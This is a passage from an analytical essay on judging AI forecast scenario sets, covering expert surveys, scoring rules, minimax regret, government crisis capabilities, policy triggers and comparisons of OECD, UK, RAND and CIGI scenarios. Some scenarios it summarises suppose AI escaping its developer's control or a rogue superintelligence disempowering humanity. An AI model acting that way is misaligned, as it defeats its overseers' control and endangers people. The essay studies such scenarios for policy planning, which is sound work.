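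Part of the difference comes from the definitions, since damage to privacy counts in one study and not in the other. The 18 risks also overlap. If they all occurred in the same futures, the chance of at least one could be little more than 10%. But people who divide a danger into 24 parts probably give it more total weight than people who see it as one item, as Fischhoff and colleagues found with the car that wouldn't start.

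### Should anyone supply numbers?

After the UN's climate panel published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* in 2000, climate scientists argued about whether the scenarios should have probabilities. The *Special Report* treated them all as equally valid and gave none a probability. In *Nature* the following year, the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers need to know how likely severe warming is. He argued that if the people who understand the scenarios best won't estimate this, others will, and probably do it worse. He showed that simply counting scenarios gives different chances of dangerous warming depending on which scenarios and climate models one combines.

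Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated measurements, but nobody can repeat the twenty-first century. Emissions also depend on what people decide to do, including what they decide after reading the scenarios. They feared that Schneider's proposal would replace uncertainty with spurious expert opinion.

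Grübler and Nakicenovic disagreed with Schneider partly about what a probability is. They had frequencies in mind, while he meant a degree of belief, which a person can have about an event that happens only once, as when a bookmaker offers odds on an election. Grübler and Nakicenovic's worry about spurious opinion is harder to answer, because it also applies to degrees of belief.

Surveys about AI provide good examples of false precision. Karger and colleagues report that economists gave moderate AI progress by 2030 an average probability of 47.4%. But the middle half of their estimates ranged from 31.5% to 64.5%, so the decimal place is meaningless and even the first digit is doubtful.

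People can also anchor on a number and adjust too little from it when they form their own views. Kokotajlo and colleagues put a year in the title of *AI 2027*. More than seven months later, they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", reminding readers that their median dates for AGI were later than 2027. By then, many readers had presumably taken the title as the forecast.

Finally, publishing a forecast can change the outcome. If a respected panel gave an AI arms race a 70% chance, governments might start one because they thought it inevitable, or negotiate because they were frightened. Either way, the 70% would no longer be right. But a vivid scenario without a number can have the same effect, so this is more a reason to take care in publishing any scenario than a reason to avoid probabilities.

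Schneider's reply still seems strong, because readers do supply their own numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adopts the OECD's four trajectories and calls all of them plausible by 2030, without saying how likely each is. A reader with no other information might give each one 25%. The same reader might give 20% to Take-Off, one of five scenarios in the UK government's 2026 set. The reader's estimate of the chance of accelerating AI would then fall by a fifth because the second set has one more scenario.

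Planners' spending decisions also imply probabilities. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million and would save £200 million, but only if AI progress is rapid. It is worth buying if the chance of rapid progress is above 10 ÷ 200 = 5%. A ministry that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, even if nobody there has written down a number. Writing the number down would at least allow others to challenge it.

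In 2008 Granger Morgan and David Keith criticised the climate scenarios on other grounds. They argued that detailed storylines make people overconfident, because a vivid path to one outcome leads them to overlook other paths to it. They also pointed out that one exact storyline has practically no chance of coming true, so it makes little sense to ask for its probability. They preferred to divide the outcome of interest into ranges and look for several ways of ending up in each.

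Their advice applies directly to AI. The race ending of *AI 2027* has a probability close to zero of happening exactly as written, however good the forecasters are. The probability that AI automates AI research before 2030 is worth discussing, because that outcome covers the race ending and thousands of other stories. A story can illustrate such a class of outcomes, but the probability of the class should never be assigned to the story.

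### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

Researchers have tried to attach forecasts to broad AI scenarios. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) collected dates for five levels of transformative AI, and the dates for the lower levels of narrow AI were the earliest and least uncertain. The most thorough attempt so far is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It had 339 experts when Murphy and colleagues reported its first results in November 2025. About 40% worked in computer science, 35% in policy, 15% in industry and 10% in economics. Superforecasters and members of the public answered the same questions.

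The three scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, whether or not people use it. A capability counts only if AI can do the task reliably and at a cost no higher than what a suitable human professional would earn in the same time.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software work | About half the jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | Almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
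| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing | Novels that could win a Pulitzer |
| Research | Good literature reviews, few new solutions | Rapid but incremental advances | Years of work in days, weeks or months |
| Household robots | Slow, and only in some homes | As fast as most people at dishes, in any US home | Faster than most people, in any home in the world |

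The experts' average answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. These are the shares of the vote that the experts expect each scenario to receive in a poll of the panel that the institute plans to hold in December 2030, not the probabilities that the scenarios will happen.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why the difference matters. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. On average, then, she expects a share of 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 = 36%. This is her best answer if the penalty is the square of the error, as it was here. If the penalty were simply the size of the error, her best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. Neither answer is 23%. One superforecaster said that he had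 misread the question, and he was probably not alone.

Ezra Karger, who works on the panel, defended the wording on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but a vote produces a figure that anyone can use to score the forecasts. The wording also separates a stubborn panellist's own opinion from what he expects his colleagues to say. titotal accepted that a scoreable question is useful but wanted the direct question as well. Asking both seems right, since the direct question would take only a few more seconds to answer after reading pages of scenario descriptions.

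The slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress, which may also have anchored the answers. In it, some homes have robots that can load a dishwasher by 2030. A critic noted in the comments on titotal's post that forecasters on Metaculus, who tend to be optimistic about AI, had put the median date for a reliable household robot in mid-2032. Experts who would have doubted the slow scenario on its own may have treated it as the least that could happen because the other two were more extreme.

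Karger and colleagues used the same three scenarios in a separate survey between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample included 69 economists and 52 people who worked in the AI industry or on AI policy. The next table compares some of their average answers with the panel's.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, mid-2025 (expected share of votes) | 28% | 49% | 23% |
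| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| General public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

On average, all these groups thought rapid progress the least likely, but their members disagreed widely. Among the AI specialists, a quarter gave slow progress a probability of less than about 17%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The sample was also unusual. Of the 4,866 experts the team contacted, 147 (3%) completed the survey, perhaps because it took eight hours on average. Weighting the economists' answers by experience and continent made little difference to the results, but it can't correct for respondents being unusually interested in AI.

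Two panellists drew opposite conclusions from the same events. One told Murphy and colleagues that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release gave no reason to expect rapid progress over the next five. Another called the progress of the last three years immense and thought highly autonomous systems could follow.

The panel has since raised its forecast of AI's importance somewhat. In spring 2026, the institute again asked how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants changed their answer by no more than one level.

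That is a modest change for such an eventful period. The median expert in the same survey predicted that AI would manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. An evaluator should therefore treat the scenario percentages, most of which date from 2025, as a record of what people thought then.

### What can be scored?

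In December 2030 the panel will vote, and each forecaster will get a score. A single score is very weak evidence of forecasting skill. With several scenarios, the Brier score is the sum of the squared gaps between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the scenario that came true and 0 for the others. If a forecaster gives four scenarios 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%, and the third comes true, the score is 0.1² + 0.5² + (1 − 0.3)² + 0.1² = 0.76. Lower is better, and somebody who knew nothing and gave each scenario 25% would do slightly better, with 3 × 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.75.

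Yet the forecaster gave a higher probability to what happened. The logarithmic score, another common rule, uses only that probability, and it reverses the ranking. The forecaster's penalty is −ln 0.3 = 1.20, and the other person's is −ln 0.25 = 1.39. Both rules reward honest probabilities in the long run, but not necessarily on a single outcome.

Even if the forecaster's probabilities were perfect, her score on a single question would depend mostly on luck. With the Brier score, she would beat equal probabilities only when the second scenario came true, which would happen half the time. Her advantage would average 0.11 per question, but it would vary so much that she would need about 30 independent questions to show it clearly.

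AI scenario sets can't provide those 30 questions soon. The OECD's set, the UK's and the panel's all describe 2030, and which scenario fits in each will depend largely on the same AI progress, so scoring all three would come close to counting one result three times. In 2020, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked a small group of experts what research on AI forecasting should prioritise. One of their top answers was how to validate forecasts that are still partly unresolved. Six years later, Sarma and colleagues still list the lack of resolved forecasts as a weakness of the field.

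A partial solution is to score forecasts on smaller questions that resolve early and bear on the scenarios. The length of tasks AI can finish, the share of work hours in which people use it, and the losses from cybercrime can all be measured every year. A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 60% chance should expect different numbers from one who gives it 5%, so a few years of results would provide some evidence about which of them to trust. Both have to state in advance how the results bear on their scenarios, because otherwise either could say afterwards that a surprising result was compatible with theirs.

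AI systems could answer such questions cheaply and in large numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes systems that search for current information, break a question into parts and combine several models' forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that the open issue is how their performance declines on less traditional ones. The chance of a takeoff is among the least traditional questions. A good record on elections and share prices is some reason to take an AI's takeoff forecast seriously, but AI forecasters, like people, have no past takeoffs to learn from.

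### Ranges and conditional forecasts

A planner who finds 23% too precise and "plausible" too vague can use a range. In the survey by Murphy and colleagues, the middle half of the experts gave between 10% and 30% for rapid progress. If somebody adopts that as a range for the probability, the £10 million safeguard with a break-even point of 5% is worth buying anywhere in it. A £40 million safeguard with the same benefit breaks even at 20%, and the range doesn't settle the matter. This tells the ministry which decision would benefit from more research on the probability, and which one wouldn't. (Other rules for choosing a plan use no probabilities at all.)

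If exactly one of the scenarios must occur and each is given a probability range, the lower ends must add up to no more than 100% and the upper ends to at least 100%. If slow progress gets 40–50%, moderate 40–50% and rapid 30–40%, even the lowest values add up to 110%, so no set of probabilities fits all three ranges. Even a wide range can understate the uncertainty, because experts can make the same mistake, and a range covering the middle half of a panel's estimates leaves out the other half.

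Another option is to leave the scenarios' probabilities open and ask what would follow from each. In the May and June 2026 wave of its panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. These are the median expert's answers.

| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
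|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes the risk as roughly five times higher with rapid progress. That is true for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the risk is more than twelve times higher. Readers who disagree about the pace of AI can use the same table with their own probabilities. Someone who gives rapid progress a 10% probability and treats every other future as slow gets a risk by 2100 of 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%. With a 30% probability the risk is 4.4%, so tripling the probability of rapid progress less than doubles the risk.

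Conditional forecasts can also show where people disagree. Karger and colleagues asked economists and AI specialists to forecast US economic growth in the late 2040s if AI progress by 2030 was rapid. The median economist predicted 3.5% a year and the median AI specialist 5.3%. The team found that most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy rather than how soon it would arrive. Even perfect probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress would therefore leave most of that disagreement unresolved.

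A conditional forecast differs from a forecast of what would happen if somebody intervened. Suppose rapid progress usually comes from a race between countries, and the race also makes war more likely. Experts would rightly expect more catastrophes in futures with rapid progress. But a government that slowed its own AI companies while the race continued might get little of the reduction from 10% to 2%, because the danger of war would remain.

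Sarma and colleagues recommend making forecasts conditional on choices that a decision-maker controls. An official can learn little from "there is a 20% chance of this event" about whether a policy would change that chance. A panel could instead estimate the risk with and without a particular treaty or safety rule, keeping everything else as it was when the government made its choice. These estimates are harder to score because only one of the two futures will happen.

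## How can a set be judged without probabilities?

Sometimes a planner doesn't need to know how likely each scenario is, because one plan does well enough in all of them. This matters most under deep uncertainty, when experts can't agree on the probabilities or on the model that would give them. An evaluator can then ask whether a scenario set changes its users' decisions, and whether those decisions get better. It is fairly easy to observe that a decision changed but harder to tell whether it improved, because outcomes depend partly on luck and nobody sees how the rejected plan would have turned out.

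### Two policies in three scenarios

Suppose a ministry can either wait or start preparing for advanced AI now. It estimates the net benefit of each policy in three scenarios.

| | Slow progress | Steady progress | Rapid progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Prepare now | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

A policy's regret in a scenario is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff any available policy would have had there. If progress is slow, a ministry that prepared gets 7 instead of 10, so its regret is 3. If progress is rapid, a ministry that waited gets 0 instead of 5, so its regret is 5. Under the minimax regret rule, the ministry chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here means preparing now.

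A robust policy does acceptably well in all or nearly all of the scenarios, even if it is the best in none. The ministry has to decide what payoff is acceptable, and whether a policy counts as robust depends on that threshold. If the threshold is 5, preparing meets it in all three scenarios and waiting meets it in two. If the threshold is 8, preparing never meets it and waiting meets it once.

An evaluator can find out what each scenario contributes by removing it and making the choice again. Without the rapid scenario, waiting has no regret, so the ministry switches to it. Removing the steady scenario doesn't change the choice, because both policies score 6 in it. That scenario might still affect the choice between two other policies, so the evaluator should run this test on decisions that the readers face.

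A well-known flaw of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody will choose can change the choice between the others. Suppose somebody proposes a gamble that has a payoff of 13 if progress is slow and 0 otherwise. This raises the best available payoff under slow progress to 13, which increases the regret of preparing from 3 to 6. The gamble's largest regret is also 6, while the largest regret of waiting is still 5, so the ministry switches from preparing to waiting.

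Minimax regret can also conflict with probabilities that the ministry has some reason to believe. Compared with preparing, waiting gains 3 under slow progress and loses 5 under rapid progress, so it is better on average if slow progress is more than 5/3 times as likely as rapid progress. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave slow progress 39% and rapid progress 14%, a ratio of 2.8. A minister who trusted these probabilities would therefore wait, but would prepare if they distrusted all such numbers and used minimax regret instead.

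### What would a government need in a crisis?

Mengesha and colleagues apply robust choice to AI emergencies by looking for abilities that a government would need in many different crises, whichever is most likely. The scenarios in their library cover four classes of threat and differ within each class on three yes-or-no features.

| Threat class | Features that distinguish its scenarios |
|---|---|
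| Loss of control | Is access to the AI concentrated? Is the harm tangible? Has AI repeatedly improved itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does somebody intend the outcome? Are they authorised to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does somebody intend the outcome? Are they authorised? Is access concentrated? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Does somebody intend the outcome? Is access concentrated? Does the AI act without human approval? |

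Three features give eight combinations, so the design calls for 32 scenarios, although the paper mentions 28 in one place and 29 in another. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose the more severe.

The team also listed 65 government capabilities. Each is an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. For each capability in each scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.

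A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. Under each rule, a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it meets the conditions.

| Rule | A scenario counts if the capability |
|---|---|
| No-regret | is needed, helps at least partly and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis and has no severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
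| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | meets the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens human existence |

(Mengesha and colleagues also use the name "minimax" for a strategy of holding whatever has no substitute, but this isn't minimax regret.)

Most of the rules ranked the capabilities similarly. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly all of them. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that if this result holds up, a government could start on these before deciding how much risk to accept. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions scored only 4%, while containing AI already in use scored 32%, the highest of any capability. Those scores are consistent with 1 and 9 scenarios out of 28.

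The agreement comes partly from how the team wrote the rules. Four of the five require a capability to help at least partly, and only the fifth, which sets a higher standard, gave a different ranking. Any case that passes the do-no-harm rule also passes the no-regret rule, and any case that passes the worst-case rule also passes the load-bearing rule. Rules this similar would often agree even if the ratings were poor.

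Mengesha and colleagues also rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two raters for each, and did the rating themselves instead of asking outside experts. They say they treat the specific ranking as tentative. A full exercise would need 65 × 28 = 1,820 assessments from each rater, with up to five answers in each. They suggest that language models could do some of this work once somebody has checked the models' ratings against experts' judgement.

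In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, which raises doubts about ranking capabilities at all. A government that funded only the top three might gain nothing. Mengesha and colleagues recognise this problem, but their method still scores each capability separately. When raters score a capability, they assume that any later capabilities it hands over to are already in place.

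The comparison between threat classes may be more useful. Mengesha and colleagues estimate the gap between what each class requires and what a government could improvise. The gap is 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions can handle more of the response. In one concentration-of-power scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", none of the 13 capabilities was indispensable. The team takes this to mean that either its list has a gap or the problem isn't suited to a crisis response.

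### A check against the UK's five worlds

The team also compared its library with the UK government's 2026 set. It scored each crisis in each of the five worlds, giving 1 if the crisis could happen as written, 0.5 if only a weaker version could, and 0 if something the crisis needed was impossible in that world. Every crisis fitted at least two worlds. Most fitted Take-Off much better than Slow Burn, which was compatible with only 14% of the library.

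The comparison shows that the government can't dismiss the library as outside the range of futures it has already published. It doesn't support Mengesha and colleagues' conclusion that preparing for these crises is "no-regret" under the government's own view of the future. A crisis that fits two worlds may be impossible in the other three, and if Slow Burn arrives, the government will have prepared for many crises that can't happen. Their no-regret rule wouldn't count this waste, because it gives the best possible score for side effects to any capability with no downside beyond the money and effort it takes, however much money that is. A minister who wants to avoid regret would also need to know what each capability costs and whether it would be worth having in Slow Burn.

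### Are the scenarios really unweighted?

Mengesha and colleagues don't weight the scenarios, because weights would bring back the predictions they want to avoid. But they score a capability by the share of scenarios in which it helps, which counts every scenario equally. A capability that helps in 9 of 28 scenarios scores 32%, the same as its chance of helping if all 28 were equally likely. They list this as a limitation, writing that the composition of the library "becomes the implicit weighting".

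Near-duplicates can therefore change the ranking. Suppose containment helps in 9 of the 28 scenarios (32%) and coordination helps in 10 (36%). Somebody then adds three slightly different stories about an AI that escapes from its developer, in all of which containment helps and coordination doesn't. Containment now helps in 12 of 31 scenarios (39%) and coordination in 10 (32%), so their order has reversed even though nobody has learned anything new about the world.

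The fixed grid helps limit how many similar scenarios a set contains, because each combination of features has room for only one. The American planners whose 15 scenarios included 12 terrorist attacks had no such limit. But somebody still has to choose the grid, and that choice affects how much of the set each topic takes up. With eight scenarios in each of four classes, loss of control makes up a quarter of the library. If the team had combined biology and cyberattacks into a single class of eight, loss of control would have made up a third.

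The ministry's choice between waiting and preparing has the same weakness if it is based on averages. Over the three scenarios, waiting averages 5.3 and preparing averages 6. Adding a second slow scenario with the same payoffs raises the averages to 6.5 for waiting and 6.25 for preparing, so the ministry would wait. Under minimax regret, the extra scenario makes no difference, because the largest regrets are still 5 for waiting and 3 for preparing.

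Minimax regret is instead sensitive to a single extreme case. Suppose a lobbyist adds a scenario in which preparing for AI prevents an economic boom, so that waiting yields 20 and preparing only 10. The largest regret of preparing rises to 10 and the ministry waits, however implausible the boom is. Even without this scenario, changing one estimate can reverse the choice. If waiting yielded 13 under slow progress instead of 10, preparing would have a regret of 6 and the ministry would wait.

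This is a serious difficulty for AI because some scenarios end in human extinction. If the ministry gives extinction a payoff of minus a million, the other scenarios hardly matter, and it will choose whichever policy does best in the extinction scenario. Somebody therefore has to decide whether that scenario is plausible enough to include, which is a rough judgement of probability. An evaluator can at least show how much the preferred policy depends on such choices by merging near-duplicate scenarios before taking an average and by removing the most extreme scenario before calculating regret. If the preferred policy changes, the evaluator should tell readers which scenario was responsible.

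### When should the plan change?

A ministry that has chosen a policy still has to decide when to reconsider it. The method of Mengesha and colleagues identifies what a government should be able to do, but not when it should invest. In Sarma and colleagues' approach to timing, forecasts help planners define a range of scenarios and decide what to watch for, so they don't have to settle on one date for AGI.

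Sarma and colleagues separate investments that are worthwhile in any scenario from policies that make sense only on a particular timeline. The first group includes technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems. The second includes strict near-term safety requirements, which assume that AGI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which assumes that it isn't. They warn that preparing too late could leave dangerous systems without safeguards, while regulating too early could protect large companies from competition and discourage useful research.

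For policies that depend on timing, they recommend triggers, which are observable events that prompt planners to reassess. They suggest two possible triggers, AI completing several-week software projects on its own or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines. The right trigger depends on the policy.

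| Policy area | What should prompt action |
|---|---|
| Safety and security | AI demonstrates a dangerous capability, even before its release |
| Research, talent and infrastructure | No trigger, because investment should continue on any timeline |
| Jobs and training | Observed changes in employment, wages and productivity |

The last row has an exception. Retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to create, so Sarma and colleagues want governments to set them up before the job losses begin.

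A trigger also has to be precise. A two-week software project takes a person about 80 hours. By May 2026, METR had found that AI could finish tasks that take a person 12 hours half the time, but could finish only 3.1-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Reaching 80 hours would take about 2.7 more doublings at 50% reliability and 4.7 at 80%. At seven months per doubling, the rate the OECD assumed, the two dates are more than a year apart. If the trigger didn't specify the reliability, officials could disagree during that time about whether AI had met it.

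Sarma and colleagues warn against trip wires that automatically set off a response. They note that AI has passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests that were expected to stay hard for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People also disagree about what a milestone means once AI reaches it. Even a careful list of indicators goes out of date quickly. In one chapter, they describe leading models as well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar reasoning problems, but in another they report that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85%.

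Their caution is reasonable, but a government that can reinterpret every trigger may never act on any of them. It could instead commit to a review. When an indicator crosses its threshold, a named committee would have a month to publish its decision to change or keep the plan.

An evaluator can also check whether the scenarios differ in something people can observe while there is still time to act, because triggers depend on such differences. In the UK set, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, so a department could not work out which of the two was arriving by testing AI models. It would have to watch adoption and job losses instead.

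### Do scenario exercises improve judgement?

All of this assumes that people decide better after using scenarios, but there is little evidence that they do. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on how scenarios affect managers' judgement, all with students. In 1993, Paul Schoemaker found that business students gave wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. But in a 1996 experiment, psychology students became more confident than a control group.

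The third, Meissner and Wulf's *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), is the most encouraging. In tests with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But as Phadnis and colleagues point out, decision quality was self-reported, and people who have worked hard on an exercise may overrate its benefits.

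Phadnis and colleagues then tested people who do this kind of work, in one-day workshops at a state transport department, a seaport and a federal transport agency in the United States. The participants included company executives and government planners invited for their knowledge. At the first two workshops, they judged whether to invest in projects such as highways, rail lines and ports, looking 30 years ahead. They answered the same questions before seeing any scenario, after working on one, and after discussing all of them. The researchers assigned people to scenarios at random, with a similar mix of organisations in each group.

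The scenarios barely changed the experts' average confidence. At the port, it was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after it. But 198 of 285 individual judgements changed, either in the recommendation or in the expert's confidence in it.

People's judgements tended to move in line with the scenario they had worked on. When a group at the port found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the judgements that changed became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. When a group found an investment wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. People who had been certain at the start changed 37% of their judgements, compared with 71% for the participants as a whole.

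At lunchtime, an expert's advice depended partly on which scenario they had been randomly assigned. The effect may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the experts' own votes helped decide which investments counted as useful. The result is good evidence that scenarios can change minds, but those changes aren't necessarily improvements. An official who read only Take-Off would probably give different advice from one who read only Slow Burn, so leaving out a scenario can also affect decisions.

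The federal workshop tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, 27 experts chose an investment strategy, ranging from committing to specific projects to setting aside money for later use. The least flexible strategy fell from 65% of their choices before they saw the scenarios to 50% after they had seen them all. Support for one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12% to 23%.

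The workshops had no control group, since the agencies wanted everybody's advice, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had a similar effect. The statistical tests also treated the 351 pairs of answers as independent, although they came from only 27 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Flexibility also has a drawback, because an agency that holds money back for a better project can't use it in the meantime to repair a bridge, for example.

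A laboratory game described in *Overcoming strategic persistence* comes closer to measuring improvement, because players had to change their strategy to succeed. Analysing several scenarios helped them switch by strengthening their belief in a new strategy, though the effect depended on how well they had done before. But any method that encourages people to switch will look good in a game that rewards switching. A fair test would include games in which the original strategy was right, to see whether scenarios also lead people to abandon good plans.

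Later experiments have weakened Schoemaker's early explanation that scenarios widen people's forecasts through the conjunction fallacy, in which a detailed story makes an outcome seem more likely. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) report that they could not reproduce the effect, and neither could Phadnis and colleagues. They add that experiments on scenario planning are still extremely rare, and that researchers have tested few of the 23 or so methods for creating scenarios. They don't expect every result to repeat exactly, since the outcome may depend on the group and the setting, but they think a real effect should appear more often than not.

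A government could run a better test of AI scenarios inexpensively by writing a plan with a serious hidden flaw, such as a cybersecurity strategy that fails if anyone can download a powerful model. One group of officials would review the plan with a scenario set, and another would spend the same time reviewing it with an ordinary briefing. If the first group found the flaw much more often, the set would have improved their judgement by a measure that doesn't rely on their own ratings. Someone who didn't help write the set should choose the flaw.

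An organisation can commission good scenarios and then ignore them. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of climate scenarios published by 24 large Australian companies. The companies were often vague about how the scenarios affected their decisions, and only some could point to concrete changes in investment, business model or risk management.

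Scenarios can also influence an organisation long after its leaders reject them. Chermack and colleagues describe a case at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a team wrote three scenarios after the director asked for a twenty-year strategy in 2005. In one, the centre worked as an integrator, connecting NASA with commercial and international partners. The centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own. Yet the centre gradually adopted the integrator idea and formed partnerships with industry. An evaluator in 2006 would have concluded that the exercise had changed nothing. However, the centre might have turned to commercial partners without any scenarios, and the study was led by an insider with more than thirty years at NASA.

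AI companies could run into the same problem. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) recommend scenario analysis and add that companies need structures and processes to make sure the results affect decisions. For example, a company could write down its release plan before a scenario exercise, then record every later change and the reason for it. An outsider could then see whether the scenarios had led the company to delay a release or add a safeguard.

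## How can sets with different parameters be compared?

Published sets of AI scenarios vary different parameters. The OECD's scenarios differ in how fast AI improves, while those in one of RAND's sets differ in which countries gain power from it. Because these two sets have no parameter in common, it works better to compare the futures they describe, by asking the same questions about each one.

### Eight questions

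An evaluator should fix the questions before reading any set closely, because otherwise the first set tends to become the standard for the rest. These eight suit most AI sets:

1. When does the scenario end?
2. What can AI do by then?
3. How fast did it get there?
4. Who controls the most advanced AI?
5. How widely do people use AI?
6. Do people misuse it, and how badly?
7. Does AI escape human control?
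8. How do the leading countries treat one another?

The evaluator answers all eight questions for every scenario and notes the passage that supports each answer. If a scenario doesn't cover a question, the evaluator answers "unsaid" rather than "no". For example, Hobbs and colleagues don't describe criminals misusing AI in any of the OECD's scenarios, but criminals could still misuse it in those futures.

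The answers should come from the full stories, because titles and parameters can mislead. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) left public backlash out of its nine parameters, yet in one of its endings protests erupt in major capitals after a wave of automated hacking. In The Corked Bottle, one of RAND's scenarios, a treaty supposedly halts AGI development, but the United States and China both skirt it and keep funding the work. Someone who coded only the title would record a halt, although the story describes a slowdown.

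Once the answers are complete, the evaluator looks for futures that every set includes, futures that only one includes, and futures that none includes.

### Two sets about power

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) present RAND's set in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task people can, and assume that it is possible and will transform the world. They looked for the most consequential outcomes rather than the most likely ones, and revised their scenarios after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers.

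| Outcome | Several actors race | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development is halted | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The assumptions behind these outcomes are more useful than the labels. In The Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap and easy to build, so governments can't keep it from criminals and political radicals. In Cold War 2, AGI stays expensive, and only the United States and China can really compete. They end up roughly equal, a gain for China because the United States loses its clear lead. In The New '90s, AI helps attackers more than defenders, so the US government takes direct control of AI development, and other countries fall more than a year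 behind.

*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes five scenarios for 2030 from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 officials, researchers and people from the AI industry discussed them in Ottawa in March 2025, at a workshop that CIGI held with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office.

- **AI Stall:** AI barely improves after 2026, but it becomes more reliable and spreads widely.
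- **Precarious Precipice:** AI comes close to AGI, and nobody knows whether the next breakthrough will take it there.
- **Hypercompetition:** Two or more companies or governments each control a superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability.
- **Hyperpower:** Only one company or government controls a superintelligence.
- **Rogue ASI:** Nobody controls the superintelligence, and it eventually destroys or disempowers humanity.

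None of Cass-Beggs and da Mota's five scenarios has AI staying at roughly human level, because they think AGI would very quickly lead to superintelligence. Three of the five therefore involve superintelligence by 2030, while it appears in only one of the OECD's eight variants. This doesn't show that CIGI thinks superintelligence is more likely than the OECD does, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme scenarios, which they saw as more challenging and usually more neglected. They consider two of the three highly unrealistic, since people probably couldn't learn to control a superintelligence so soon.

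### Five sets side by side

Together with the UK government's 2026 set, these sets contain 27 scenarios, so the eight questions need 216 answers. The table below condenses the answers to one entry per set.

| Question | OECD | UK | CFG | RAND | CIGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End date | Mid-2030 | 2030 | 2029 in Plateau and Big AI | None | 2030 |
| Capability | From the 2025 level to superintelligence | From beating people at a minority of cognitive tasks to beating experts at virtually all | From a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion | AGI, unless something halts it | From about the 2026 level to superintelligence |
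| Speed | Stalls, slows, continues or accelerates | Slows, continues or takes off | Gradual, or fast because AI automates research | Mostly unsaid | From a stall to exponential growth |
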